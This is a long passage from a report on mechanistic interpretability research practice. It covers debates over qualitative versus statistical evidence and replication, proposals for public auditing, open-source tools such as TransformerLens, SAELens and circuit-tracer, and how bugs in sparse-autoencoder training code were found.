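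Tom Henighan, a member of the team, gave a reason not to wait until a theory is secure. He expected the first theories in interpretability to be wrong, perhaps including superposition, but thought they could still lead to useful results. His example was the theory that heat is a weightless substance, called caloric, that flows from hot objects to cold ones. The theory was wrong, but Sadi Carnot used it to work out a principle that still underlies the theory of heat engines.

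However, open checking depends on volunteers, who may have other priorities. Nanda prefers to do research for its scientific value and fit it to reviewers' expectations at the end, but admits that this is easier from a fortunate position and that careers depend on publishing. The reply is that experienced researchers respect honest work, and Nanda reports receiving only positive feedback for publishing negative results. That will reassure a researcher with many readers more than a student who has to choose between a replication and a new method.

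### Evidence that people have to look at

Much of the evidence about sparse dictionaries consists of examples, such as the texts that activate a latent. Olah and Adam Jermyn defend this kind of evidence in a note on Anthropic's site, *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024). They argue that young sciences usually begin with qualitative discoveries and later learn what to count. Biologists had to discover cells before doctors could count white blood cells.

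Olah and Jermyn's main worry about numbers is that a single figure hides most of what is going on. Their example is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with the same mean, standard deviation and correlation. On a chart, one is a rough line and another a smooth curve. Researchers in a mature science know what their standard measurements can miss. In interpretability, Olah and Jermyn often see researchers define a metric, claim that it corresponds to some property, and then measure it with great care, which is wasted if the metric doesn't track the property. Anthropic had made this mistake with a different penalty for training SAEs. The summary numbers looked promising, and the team noticed the problem only when it read through the latents.

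They also argue that the usual way of testing hypotheses assumes that researchers know which hypotheses to consider. A physicist in the 1800s could have compared several explanations of why the Sun shines, but none would have involved nuclear physics. A single number can help researchers choose between two known explanations, but it does little to help them think of a new one.

Olah and Jermyn judge whether a qualitative result is real by looking for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so detailed that it must come from the object under study rather than from noise or the measuring instrument. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope, they were too complex and regular to be a flaw in the lens. That would have been true even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull samples and left them out of his report. Olah and Jermyn therefore think that a sufficiently striking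 result can be trusted even if the examples were cherry-picked.

This works better for showing that a pattern exists than for explaining what it means. Olah and Jermyn give the example of the weights between curve-detecting neurons in an image network, where people could argue over the interpretation but there is clearly a pattern. They also warn that a pattern may come from something other than the network. Some methods for highlighting the parts of an image that matter to a network produce detailed pictures, but most of the detail comes from the original image. The texts that activate an SAE latent raise the same problem, because text has structure of its own. Nanda gives a narrower rule that one trustworthy example is enough to show that something can happen, but any broader claim needs randomly chosen examples alongside the selected ones.

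Readers can judge qualitative evidence only if they can see it. Researchers who value qualitative work therefore have an additional reason to publish whole dictionaries and dashboards, where anyone can look up the latents that the authors did not choose to show.

### Stricter scientific standards

Casper thought that far too much interpretability research rested on selected examples. In a series of twelve posts on the Alignment Forum in 2023, Casper criticized work on image networks and small language models, most of it older than the SAE papers. One target was feature visualization, which generates an image that activates a neuron strongly. A well-known 2017 paper on the method, with Olah as first author, opened with pictures that are easy to describe. Casper compared them with random examples from a deep layer of another network, which were much murkier and, in Casper's experience, typical.

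Casper also considered it essential to compare generated images with real photographs, which the 2017 paper had not done. The paper supported its reading of one neuron with real photographs that activated it, and Casper asked why researchers shouldn't just use the photographs. When another group tested how well people could predict a neuron's response, real images helped more than generated ones. A commenter objected that the paper had answered Casper's question with cases where generated images showed which aspect of similar photographs a neuron was responding to. Casper accepted that the two kinds of image could complement each other, but still wanted a test on a task instead of an appeal to intuition.

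Researchers can select tasks as well as examples. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that end just before the name of a recipient. In one example, Mary and John go shopping, John hands someone some milk, and the model has to name that person. They described a procedure that finds all the names, removes any that occur twice, and outputs the one that remains. Casper tried a different kind of sentence, in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives a pair to someone. Bob and Charlie both occur twice, so the procedure would answer Alice, but GPT-2 small correctly answered Charlie. The procedure may well describe what the model does on the sentences in the study, but it doesn't explain how the model identifies the recipient in general.

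A large network also contains so many possible subnetworks that a search is likely to turn up some that look meaningful. Casper pointed to work from 2020 in which researchers got a network to perform a task by deleting some of its weights and leaving the rest unchanged. A subnetwork that can do a task on its own may therefore not be the part that the full network uses for it.

Casper proposed judging an interpretation by whether it helps people predict how the model will handle new inputs, control the model by editing it, or replace it with a simpler program that does the same job. Casper also thought researchers should compare their methods with any other technique that achieves the same end, including those outside interpretability. Casper did not object to exploratory work, and praised several studies for their thoroughness, but thought exploration should not make up most of the field.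 Casper called selected examples "not an acceptable standard" for research that its supporters promoted as protecting real people.

Casper attributed part of the trouble to interpretability researchers interested in AI safety cutting themselves off from others. Their work on superposition overlapped with an older academic literature on "disentanglement", so two groups were studying much the same problem under different names. When someone argued that restating old ideas can be productive, Casper, posting as scasper, agreed that it sometimes is, but thought that in this case it had caused confusion and a lot of unproductive work on toy problems.

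Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described a similar split in 2024. They traced the word "mechanistic" through two communities, one in academic research on language processing and a newer one that grew out of concern about AI safety. Much of the academic work fits the technical definitions of mechanistic interpretability, but people do not always call it that, because the word now also indicates which community a researcher belongs to. Researchers who overlook the other community's work may also overlook its baselines and the mistakes it has learned to avoid.

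Méloux and colleagues (2025) treat interpretation as a problem of statistical inference. They argue that interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even of spurious patterns, so researchers should state how uncertain an explanation is and test it against specific alternatives. If a researcher compares a concept with 10,000 unrelated latents and accepts any match that would occur by chance at most one time in twenty, about 500 latents will pass. Nanda's guide recommends a threshold of one in a thousand for exploratory work, which would still pass about ten. In a separate paper, Méloux and colleagues argue that several circuits can account for the same behavior equally well. In such cases, repeating the same test on more data may never show which one is right.

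The latest contribution is *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, by Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026). They ask what a researcher can justifiably conclude from a given kind of finding, and draw on several decades of similar arguments in neuroscience. They start from the premise that every observation depends partly on how the researcher measured it, then identify five gaps between an observation and an explanation.

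The Arabic latent illustrates two of these gaps. It fires on Arabic script, so the model contains information about the script, but a network can contain information that it never uses. Bricken and colleagues showed by removing the latent that the model does use it, but their test did not show what the latent does. Hu and colleagues explain the difference with an example from zebra finches. Silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song at once, yet the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect came partly from the shock to other regions. Removal tests on language models have a similar complication, because later parts of a model can partly compensate for the loss of an earlier one. To find out what a part does, researchers have to predict which later quantities will change when they disturb it and which will stay the same.

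Another gap is in how the parts work together. When researchers briefly silenced one side of a mouse's motor cortex, that side's activity for a planned movement soon returned to normal. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. It took both experiments to show that each side could keep the plan going and restore it in the other.

The two remaining gaps concern the level of explanation. Researchers who use SAEs tend to assume that latents are the right units, but Hu and colleagues want them to treat this as a hypothesis. They cite evidence that individual latents can vary between training runs while the space the latents cover together stays much the same. If so, an explanation in terms of that space might hold up better than one in terms of single latents. Hu and colleagues also want researchers to look for what stays constant across such changes,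 then reconsider their choice of unit.

Olah and Jermyn's note is older than most of these proposals but contains the main objection to them. A strict test is only as good as its metric, and a field that insists on familiar statistics may reward researchers for carefully measuring the wrong thing. Hu and colleagues partly avoid this because they do not prescribe a metric and intend researchers to return to their questions as evidence comes in. Casper would respond by testing whether an interpretation is useful, which doesn't require agreement on how to measure interpretability. But a new method can fail a practical test because it is immature or, as Nanda notes, because the researchers were incompetent or unlucky, so a strict rule could end promising work too early.

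### Permanent public review

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens with two studies that passed peer review but reached contradictory conclusions about how small networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A third paper later found that each was partly right, and that their results could not be compared because their methods differed.

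Nanda, who co-wrote the earlier study, also uses it as a warning. Nanda had worked out the algorithm that the network should use before the team had its main evidence, and felt very confident when the results seemed to confirm it. Later work found that a different explanation was correct. Lan and colleagues are less harsh on the original study and treat both explanations as partly correct. On either account, a correct prediction made in advance was not enough to establish the explanation.

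Lan and colleagues think the field already does a good deal of useful checking but loses track of the results. They cite a LessWrong comment in which a researcher tested Wang and colleagues' account of GPT-2 small with another method. The test recovered only a fraction of the effect that the original measure suggested, and the researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers. Someone may have resolved the question since, but a newcomer who reads the original paper would not know that anyone had raised it. Similar discussions happen on Discord and Twitter, where they are even harder to find and may disappear.

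Lan and colleagues propose a platform, which they describe as an extension of LessWrong, where researchers could post failed experiments, partial results and criticisms of a single chart, and others could continue the work. Each claim could have its own page listing the experiments and assumptions it depends on. If someone showed that one of those assumptions was false, the platform would mark the claim as doubtful and alert everyone following it. Over time, users would turn recurring lessons into guidelines that could be revised. (Lan and colleagues use "replication" for repeating exactly the same study and "reproduction" for varying its conditions, roughly the reverse of this report's usage.)

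An invented medical study shows how an auditor might use such guidelines. The researchers in the example want to know which parts of a model recognize the signs of a heart attack in a short description of a patient. They use activation patching. First they replace the important symptoms in the description, so that the model stops labeling the case as urgent. Then they copy the activation of one part, k, from the run on the original description and see how far the correct answer returns:

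effect(k) = F(altered description, with part k from the original run) − F(altered description)

Here F is a measure of how well the model does. The auditors confirm that the altered descriptions are realistic, and reproduce the main results on new cases. But the study used the probability of the answer "urgent" as F, which can rise for irrelevant reasons. Suppose the model gives "urgent" and "not urgent" a score of 1 each, and "unclear" a score of 3. The probability of "urgent" is then 11%. If patching lowers the score of "unclear" to 1, the probability rises to 33%, although the model is no better at telling urgent cases from others. The auditors therefore use the difference between two scores:

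Δℓ = z(urgent) − z(not urgent)

In the numerical example, this value is zero before and after patching. In the invented study, several parts that had seemed important turn out to have little effect or a negative one, and the auditors reject the study's main conclusion.

Lan and colleagues also want language models to help with the checking, since there are too many claims for people to trace by hand. Their trial version compares a written explanation of a circuit with a list of ten criteria. On a toy example, it found evidence for eight. It found no evidence that the authors had repeated the analysis with other random seeds or considered equally good alternatives when removing parts. The tool is useful for spotting omissions, but it checks only the written explanation, so it cannot show whether the authors ran an experiment correctly.

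A common objection is that the field is too young for such guidelines. Lan and colleagues reply that they want minimal rules that people can change, and that general techniques such as patching will probably outlast any particular tool. They also warn that a study can pass a checklist and still be wrong.

The practical difficulty is finding reviewers. Lan and colleagues admit that the platform depends on active users and that they have none yet. They hope to attract reviewers with public profiles that could serve as a résumé, and with credit for small contributions, as on the code-sharing site GitHub. They take the discussions on LessWrong as proof that researchers will do this kind of work. But those researchers can already discuss research there, and a better archive may not persuade them to move.

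Two other proposals would rely less on volunteers. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues suggested in 2025 that machine learning conferences create a track for refutations and critiques, which would let people earn a publication by showing that an earlier paper was wrong. Second Look Research aims to replicate interpretability and AI safety papers and collect the replications in one place with open code. A dedicated group can check papers that nobody else finds exciting, though it still has to decide which ones are worth the effort.

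### How much of this is in practice

Of the three approaches, only open checking is routine. Researchers regularly release code and dictionaries, and Anthropic has continued to publish its informal updates. But authors don't have to release anything, and nobody has the job of checking what they release.

Researchers have adopted parts of the stricter approach but have not agreed on a common standard. Lan and colleagues point to InterpBench, a set of 86 partly artificial networks whose circuits are known in advance, and to MIB, a benchmark that ranks methods on hidden test data. Nanda has also moved closer to Casper's position. In a talk at the end of 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said their team at Google DeepMind had given up its more ambitious attempts at reverse engineering and now preferred problems on current models where it could test whether a method helped,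 much as Casper had asked in 2023.

Permanent public review is still a proposal, but parts of it exist. ARBOR, a project started by David Bau's laboratory, lets people post questions about reasoning models, share partial results and find collaborators. Other sites and journals collect reproductions or negative results from across machine learning. Lan and colleagues concluded in 2026 that interpretability research still had no widely accepted and consistently enforced way to check its results.

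### Five disputed questions

The history of sparse dictionaries offers a way to test these views, because they lead to different expectations. Supporters of open checking would expect free code and dictionaries to let more people pursue more ideas. Casper's criticism suggests that if a close-knit community tends to choose problems that suit its methods, making those methods easier to use could strengthen the habit.

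The disagreement about errors is similar. Nanda expects that readers with the code can find out what went wrong. Lan and colleagues accept that readers often do, but think the corrections reach too few people. Some errors may also be hard to find by reading code, such as a metric that works as intended but measures the wrong thing.

It is not always clear what a successful replication has shown. Nanda values replications because they should change how likely people think a result is to be true. But if Méloux and colleagues are right that several explanations can fit the same behavior, two teams may agree because they used the same method, and both may have missed a better explanation. Hu and colleagues would also ask whether the individual latents had recurred, or the space they cover, or only the overall behavior.

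Nanda and Casper agree that interpretability papers too often lack strong baselines, but they expect different people to supply them. If the open community corrects itself as well as Nanda hopes, the people who built and used sparse dictionaries should have run many of the most damaging tests themselves. Those tests should have come mainly from outsiders if the community is as isolated as Casper says.

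A final question is what peer review adds when a result has been public for months. Olah and Jermyn worry that familiar charts and statistics can make weak work look defensible, and Nanda thinks reviewers care too much about novelty. Lan and colleagues want to keep peer review but point out that it ends before later work can expose a mistake. The best evidence for peer review would be cases where reviewers made authors run an important test that no reader of the public draft had asked for.

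## Whether shared libraries widened or narrowed the research agenda

By 2024, free libraries did much of the work that people replicating Conjecture's report had had to do themselves. There is evidence that the libraries both widened and narrowed the research agenda. Students and independent researchers improved the methods, and laboratories adopted some of their improvements. But much of the research continued to focus on a few small models, and several of the largest changes of direction followed papers by Anthropic.

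### What the main tools do

Nanda wrote the library TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, which had a private tool called Garcon for inspecting and changing models as they ran. In the library's documentation, *Transformer Lens*, Nanda describes trying independent research and becoming "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". There was good free software for training and running models, but very little for looking inside them. Nanda modeled the core features on Garcon and tried to minimize the time between having an idea and seeing a result.

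TransformerLens gives every important internal point of a model a name, such as "blocks.8.hook_resid_pre" for the main channel just before block 8. Researchers can attach a function, called a hook, to any of these points to store the activation or change it before the model continues. The names are the same across models, so a researcher can often move an experiment to another model by changing one word. To make this possible, the developers rewrote each kind of model in a single shared implementation. TransformerLens' *Getting Started* notes that this makes the code hard to read. Researchers also couldn't use the library on a new kind of model until someone had rewritten that model in the shared implementation.

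The library nnsight leaves the model's original code in place. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) demonstrate the library by setting three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to a high value, after which the model continues "The truth is the" with a word like "lie". This takes three lines of code with nnsight and six with ordinary hooks. The larger benefit is that researchers need less hardware of their own. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of graphics memory, which few universities can spare. With one extra setting, nnsight sends a description of the experiment to NDIF, a publicly funded service that keeps large models loaded and shares each copy among many users, whereas Garcon needed a separate copy for each user.

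Two more libraries deal with the dictionaries themselves. Samuel Marks and colleagues' dictionary_learning trains SAEs on activations that nnsight collects. SAELens, by Bloom, Chanin and others, can also train SAEs, but its most useful part for a newcomer is a catalogue of already trained ones, which users load by giving a release name and a position in the model. According to Decode Research's *SAELens* documentation, the dictionaries work with TransformerLens, nnsight or any other way of extracting activations. Users can also write a loader for dictionaries from another library and contribute it to the catalogue.

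Neuronpedia's dashboards save researchers from running a model over millions of tokens to see what one latent responds to. Visitors can also enter a text and search a whole dictionary for the latents that fire on it.

Circuit-tracer, the newest of the main tools, is the library that Hanna and Piotrowski built for Anthropic's circuit-tracing method. It draws attribution graphs and lets the user change a latent to test whether a graph is right. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit-Tracer* that researchers previously had to combine several complex libraries to do this. The team tested the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

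### A small study with these tools

Suppose a newcomer wants to know how GPT-2 small completes dates. They can load the model with TransformerLens and one of Bloom's dictionaries with SAELens, each in a few lines of code. For years the obvious choice was the dictionary for the residual stream before block 8, because Bloom and Chanin (2024) used it as their example in *SAELens Training*.

The newcomer then runs the model on "The meeting is on the 3rd of" and stores the activation at the last token, a list of 768 numbers. The SAE's encoder turns it into 24,576 latent strengths, nearly all of them zero. The newcomer looks up the strongest latents on Neuronpedia. One of them, latent j, seems to fire just before the name of a month.

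To test whether the model uses this latent, the newcomer removes (or ablates) it by subtracting what it writes from the activation:

x′ = x − f_j d_j

Here f_j is the strength of the latent and d_j is its direction. The model continues from x′ instead of x. The newcomer could also have fed the model the SAE's rebuilt activation without latent j, but then part of any change would come from the SAE's reconstruction error. Subtracting from the original activation leaves everything else as it was. The effect is the change in the log probability that the next word is a month:

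effect = ln p(month | x) − ln p(month | x′)

If the probability falls from 60% to 15%, the effect is ln 4, or about 1.39. The newcomer needs a baseline to judge that number, so they remove the other active latents one at a time. If those removals usually change the result by about 0.05, latent j clearly matters for this sentence. The next step would be to try many other sentences.

Only some of these steps ever required a laboratory's private code. Researchers could always write hooks by hand in PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks, although this was slow and error-prone. Getting a dictionary was harder before the first open training code came out in June 2023. Readers of *Towards Monosemanticity* could look at a latent's dashboard but could not remove the latent, because Anthropic had not released the model. The shared libraries mainly helped by letting one person do all of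 these steps on the same model.

### Methods that began outside the laboratories

If open tools widened the research agenda, the laboratories should have adopted some methods that outsiders developed first. The most likely candidates are transcoders, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs.

Laboratories and students built on each other's work on transcoders. In early 2024, Dunefsky, then a student at Yale, and colleagues including Chlenski, a student at Columbia, took up the Anthropic team's suggestion and tested transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Google DeepMind included a set of transcoders in Gemma Scope that summer. In 2025 Anthropic built its circuit-tracing method on a cross-layer version and named the students' work as one of the two closest to its own. When Anthropic released circuit-tracer, it used Google DeepMind's transcoders for the Gemma graphs, as *Open-sourcing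 circuit tracing tools* (2025) acknowledges.

In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Bussmann, Leask and Nanda made a small change to OpenAI's TopK rule. Bart Bussmann was an independent researcher and Patrick Leask was at Durham University. TopK keeps the same number of latents, k, on every token, even though some tokens carry much more information than others. BatchTopK keeps k latents per token on average across a whole batch. Suppose k is 2 and the batch has two tokens. Three latents have strengths of 5, 4 and 3 on the first token and 1, 0.5 and 0.2 on the second. TopK keeps the two largest on each token, which are 5 and 4 on the first and 1 and 0.5 on the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, which are 5, 4, 3 and 1, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch.

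On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK beat both TopK and JumpReLU, a method from Google DeepMind that learns a separate threshold for each latent. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU, but preserved the model's predictions better only at the lowest of three values of k. The team did not test whether people could interpret the latents.

Other researchers widely adopted BatchTopK. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for every SAE, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses it as a baseline, and *Priors in Time* (2025), which Goodfire lists among its own research, analyzes it alongside TopK. But the large suites of dictionaries released by Google DeepMind and Alibaba use JumpReLU or ordinary TopK.

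Matryoshka SAEs got further. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) wanted to fix feature absorption, in which a specialized latent takes over part of a general one. For example, in a model trained on children's stories, they found that one latent in a dictionary of 300 fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names, including "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate latent for that name had taken over. Training rewards this because the SAE can rebuild the activation with one latent instead of two if the "Lily" latent also writes the direction for female words.

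A Matryoshka SAE is a set of nested dictionaries, named after the Russian dolls. The first might be the first 300 latents, the second the first 1,000, and so on. Each has to rebuild the activation on its own:

loss = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

In this formula, x̂_m is the activation rebuilt from only the first m latents. (The full loss also has a term that prevents dead latents.) The smallest dictionary has no latent for "Lily", so its latent for female words has to fire on the name. On Gemma 2 2B, the method reduced absorption and made it easier to detect and remove particular concepts, though it reconstructed activations slightly less accurately.

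Anthropic's circuit-tracing team had run into a related problem. It wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found that no single latent fired on all of them. The team mentioned Matryoshka SAEs as a possible remedy. Google DeepMind used the method in Gemma Scope 2, and its *Gemma Scope* page lists Matryoshka training among the release's main improvements.

Laboratories clearly adopted two of the three methods. But Nanda co-authored all three papers and worked at Google DeepMind, so the company could have learned about the methods without any public post. Anthropic's use of transcoders is better evidence that ideas spread through open publication, since none of the transcoder paper's authors worked there. Openness mattered more clearly at an earlier stage, when the outsiders were doing their research. They could run their experiments because GPT-2, Pythia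 and Gemma were free to download, and they could compare their methods with TopK and JumpReLU because the laboratories had published both.

### Training programs

Two of these methods came out of MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Dunefsky and Chlenski did their work in Nanda's group there in the winter of 2024, and Bussmann, Leask and Nanda thank the program for facilitating theirs. MATS gave people outside the laboratories time and supervision, but it also gave the mentors considerable influence over what those people studied.

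ARENA, a training course in AI safety research, reaches people at an earlier stage. Its interpretability exercises, by Callum McDougall, use TransformerLens and come with solutions and code to copy. The library's description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *TransformerLens*, recommends them to beginners. In one exercise, students replicate Wang and colleagues' study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences with a name. McDougall also wrote ARENA's tutorial on nnsight and later contributed to Gemma Scope 2. Google DeepMind announced with that release that ARENA would move its exercises to the new dictionaries, so the tools beginners practice with depend partly on a laboratory's recent releases.

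One student, Zach Goldfine, went beyond the exercises and built a tool for replicating interpretability papers on different models while still working through the course. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports that he used it for a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts, on six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Participants in SPAR, another mentoring program, ran experiments on cross-layer transcoders in the fall of 2025, according to a post on LessWrong. These projects brought new people into the field, but both started from work Anthropic had published.

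### Small models and supported models

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues offer the best count of which models interpretability researchers study. They recorded the largest open model in each of 184 papers from an existing survey of the field, then looked up each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models scoring below 40%, although much better open models were available by then.

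Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think engineering difficulties explain part of the gap. This is plausible, though they have an interest in the explanation because they built nnsight and NDIF to remove those difficulties. Small models are also cheaper, quicker to experiment on and easier to compare with earlier work, so researchers might choose them even if every model were equally easy to load.

The history of TransformerLens provides more direct evidence that tools limited the choice of models. Larson (2026), the library's main maintainer, writes in *TransformerLens 3.0* that "new model support lagged behind the field" while requests for particular models piled up. Version 2.0 supported about two dozen families of models. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 individual models. It does this by replacing the shared implementation with each model's original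 code from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, so the library needs only an adapter that translates the names of the model's parts. Larson was also working on a tool that would have Claude draft these adapters.

Dictionaries limit research more tightly, because each one works only for the model and position it was trained on. The SAELens documentation opened with GPT-2 small in 2024 and now opens with Gemma 2 2B. Much of the work covered in this section also used these two models. Transcoders, BatchTopK, Matryoshka SAEs, circuit-tracer and Goodfire's replication of circuit tracing all started on one or both of them. These five projects include some of the most widely used methods in the field, but they are not a representative sample.

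The range of models has grown considerably since then. In January 2025 Goodfire released dictionaries for one layer each of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, which is hundreds of times the size of GPT-2 small. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models, including some that use only part of their network for each token. The kinds of dictionary are less varied, as a comparison in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows.

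| Suite | Models | What the dictionaries cover | How latents are selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | main channel, attention, MLPs, transcoders | TopK |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | main channel, attention, MLPs, transcoders | JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | main channel, attention, MLPs, transcoders | JumpReLU |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3, Qwen3.5 | main channel | TopK |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 chat models | main channel, attention, MLPs | JumpReLU |

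All five suites cover every layer of their models and use one of two selection rules, which makes them easy to compare. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested 44 released dictionaries from four suites on the same text. Training them all would have been very expensive. The paper also tested six from Qwen-Scope, whose creators filter out unusually large activations but do not specify the exact threshold, so outsiders can download the dictionaries but cannot repeat the training exactly. The Qwen3-Instruct team trained on a public dataset partly to avoid this kind of problem.

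A lack of library support should matter less as AI systems do more of the programming. Lin and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that building a new interpretability tool often takes a few dollars and a good prompt. They thought the harder problem was now finding out what already existed, so they started a public directory of tools, papers and replications.

### What the usage figures can show

Figures on use are patchy. Neuronpedia users made more than 7,000 attribution graphs in the roughly ten weeks after circuit-tracer came out in May 2025. Outsiders can't tell from this total how many people made the graphs or how many graphs led to a finding. Download counts would better measure who uses a dictionary, but Google's *Gemma Scope 2* landing page holds no dictionaries and does not track downloads.

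People can bookmark a project on GitHub by giving it a star. An undated count in SourcePulse's *TransformerLens* listing shows 2,593 stars about three years after the library's creation, and SourcePulse's *circuit-tracer* listing shows 2,210 after two months. Circuit-tracer is unlikely to have had nearly as many regular users by then, since Anthropic's circuit-tracing papers had attracted a great deal of attention and starring a project takes one click.

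Lists of research are more informative, though someone has to choose the entries. The TransformerLens description includes a gallery of eight studies that involved the library, not counting examples contributed by users. Their subjects range from how a small network learns arithmetic to how an Othello-playing model represents the board. The library supported varied work, but Nanda, who created it, wrote or co-wrote five of the eight studies.

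None of these figures can separate the effect of a tool from the reasons people built it. Researchers may study Gemma 2 2B because it has dictionaries, but Google DeepMind presumably trained those dictionaries because it expected people to study the model. Developers also respond to demand. For example, Hanna and a researcher at Meta added a new type of transcoder to circuit-tracer so that it would work with Meta's transcoders. A better test would take two similar models, only one of which received dictionaries, and count the papers on each before and after the dictionaries came out.

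### Who started the large changes of direction

Anthropic's publications repeatedly prompted work elsewhere, and other groups sometimes adopted even the details of its methods. When Goodfire trained its Llama dictionaries, for example, it started from the recipe in Anthropic's informal update of April 2024. Some work did begin at other groups. Conjecture's report came before *Towards Monosemanticity*, and OpenAI introduced TopK for SAEs.

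Circuit tracing is the clearest example of Anthropic's influence. Within a few months of the original papers, the Anthropic fellows, the open research group EleutherAI, and Goodfire had each written their own version of the method. In August 2025 Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published a joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research. For part of the report, four teams split the work of building and testing eleven types of transcoder, which Neuronpedia thought would have been slower and more burdensome for a single team. Shared tools made this division of work possible, and they also meant that five organizations were working on one company's method at once.

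The joint report describes a drawback of relying on that method. Other researchers had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs for the same task show many separate latents, each for a particular combination of numbers, rather than a helix, because training a transcoder preserves information but not its geometric arrangement. A researcher who used only circuit-tracer would probably conclude that the model adds numbers with a large lookup table.

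The same openness lets others change the method or argue against it. OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University, extended circuit tracing to attention, which moves information between tokens and which the original method had left largely unexplained. OpenAI instead trained models whose weights are mostly zero, so that the neurons themselves might be easier to follow. Neuronpedia hosts tools for both approaches.

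*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) challenges the assumption behind most of the libraries, that circuit tracing needs learned dictionaries. The researchers still tested it on one of Anthropic's case studies. They repeated the study with a model's ordinary neurons in place of cross-layer transcoders and got similar results.

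## How errors in shared code and metrics were found

When many researchers rely on the same code, one mistake can affect all their results, but more people can also notice it. After Joseph Bloom released dictionaries for GPT-2 small in February 2024, a reader found a bug in the training code overnight, and another researcher found several problems with the measurements while trying to match the published scores.

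### Training in 3 hours instead of 20

Bloom trained 12 SAEs, one for the residual stream before each layer of the model. Each had 24,576 latents, or 32 for every number in an activation, and was trained on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The table gives Bloom's scores for five of the SAEs. The last column is the model's loss when it runs on the rebuilt activations. The model's loss without an SAE was about 3.3.

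| Layer | L0 | Explained variance | Latents alive | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.24 | 99.15% | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 3 | 25.75 | 96.97% | 86.3% | 3.48 |
| 6 | 49.68 | 93.90% | 100% | 3.44 |
| 9 | 71.10 | 92.05% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 11 | 59.16 | 93.30% | 100% | 3.57 |

A week earlier, Bloom had needed 20 hours to train an SAE with about 50,000 latents on a billion tokens. One of the new SAEs took 3 hours. Bloom credited the speedup to ghost gradients, a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training, and a better starting value for the offset b_dec.

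Ghost gradients seemed to matter most. Bloom had previously reset dead latents three times during each run, and the SAE had needed time to recover after each reset. If ghost gradients kept the latents alive, Bloom could skip the resets, train on fewer tokens and start with a smaller dictionary. The reductions in tokens and dictionary size account for the whole speedup. The number of tokens times the number of latents fell by a factor of (1,000/300) × (50/25), or about 6.7, and training time fell by the same factor, from 20 hours to 3.

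### A misplaced exponential

Anthropic recommended ghost gradients in its informal update for January 2024. The method is meant to make dead latents useful by training them on the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Anthropic counted a latent as dead if it had not fired for 2 million tokens. The method runs only the dead latents, with an exponential function in place of ReLU. It then scales their combined output to half the length of the missing part and measures the squared error between the two. Finally, it scales this error to the size of the ordinary reconstruction error and adds it to the training loss.

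The exponential is there because ReLU is flat for negative scores. If z is the score of a dead latent, which is negative on every text, then

exp(z) > 0, with slope exp(z) > 0

At z = −2, for example, the value and the slope are both about 0.14, so training can change the dead latent's output by changing its score. The combined output starts out shorter than the part it has to match, so training tends to raise the scores until some of the latents fire again.

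Bloom's code applied the exponential to the output of ReLU instead of replacing ReLU with it. For any negative z, this gives

exp(ReLU(z)) = exp(0) = 1, with slope 0

Every dead latent now had a strength of exactly 1, whatever its score. Training could still change the latent's output direction, but the encoder, which determines when a latent fires, received no gradient from the extra term. The ghost gradients therefore could not make dead latents fire again, which was their purpose.

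The bug did not show in the scores, because Bloom had halved the number of latents at about the same time. Smaller dictionaries tend to have fewer dead latents, so the improvement looked like the one expected from ghost gradients. After a reader pointed out the bug, Bloom ran further experiments and worked out what had happened. The SAEs were still quite good, and the corrected code left even fewer latents dead.

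The published table showed that 20% of the latents in the first layer, or about 4,900, were dead, whereas Anthropic had reported that ghost gradients often left none. This was a sign of trouble, but a reader would have needed some reason to be suspicious, since the later layers had no dead latents. Bloom put two corrections at the top of the post and changed some of the text, but a passage further down still attributes the low proportion of dead latents to ghost gradients.

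In February, Anthropic reported that a bug in its ghost gradients code had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, so the extra term meant for dead latents had applied to all of them. When the team removed the bug, it found that the bug had improved the ordinary training loss. The team also became less confident in recommending ghost gradients, which had been a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference in early experiments on larger models.

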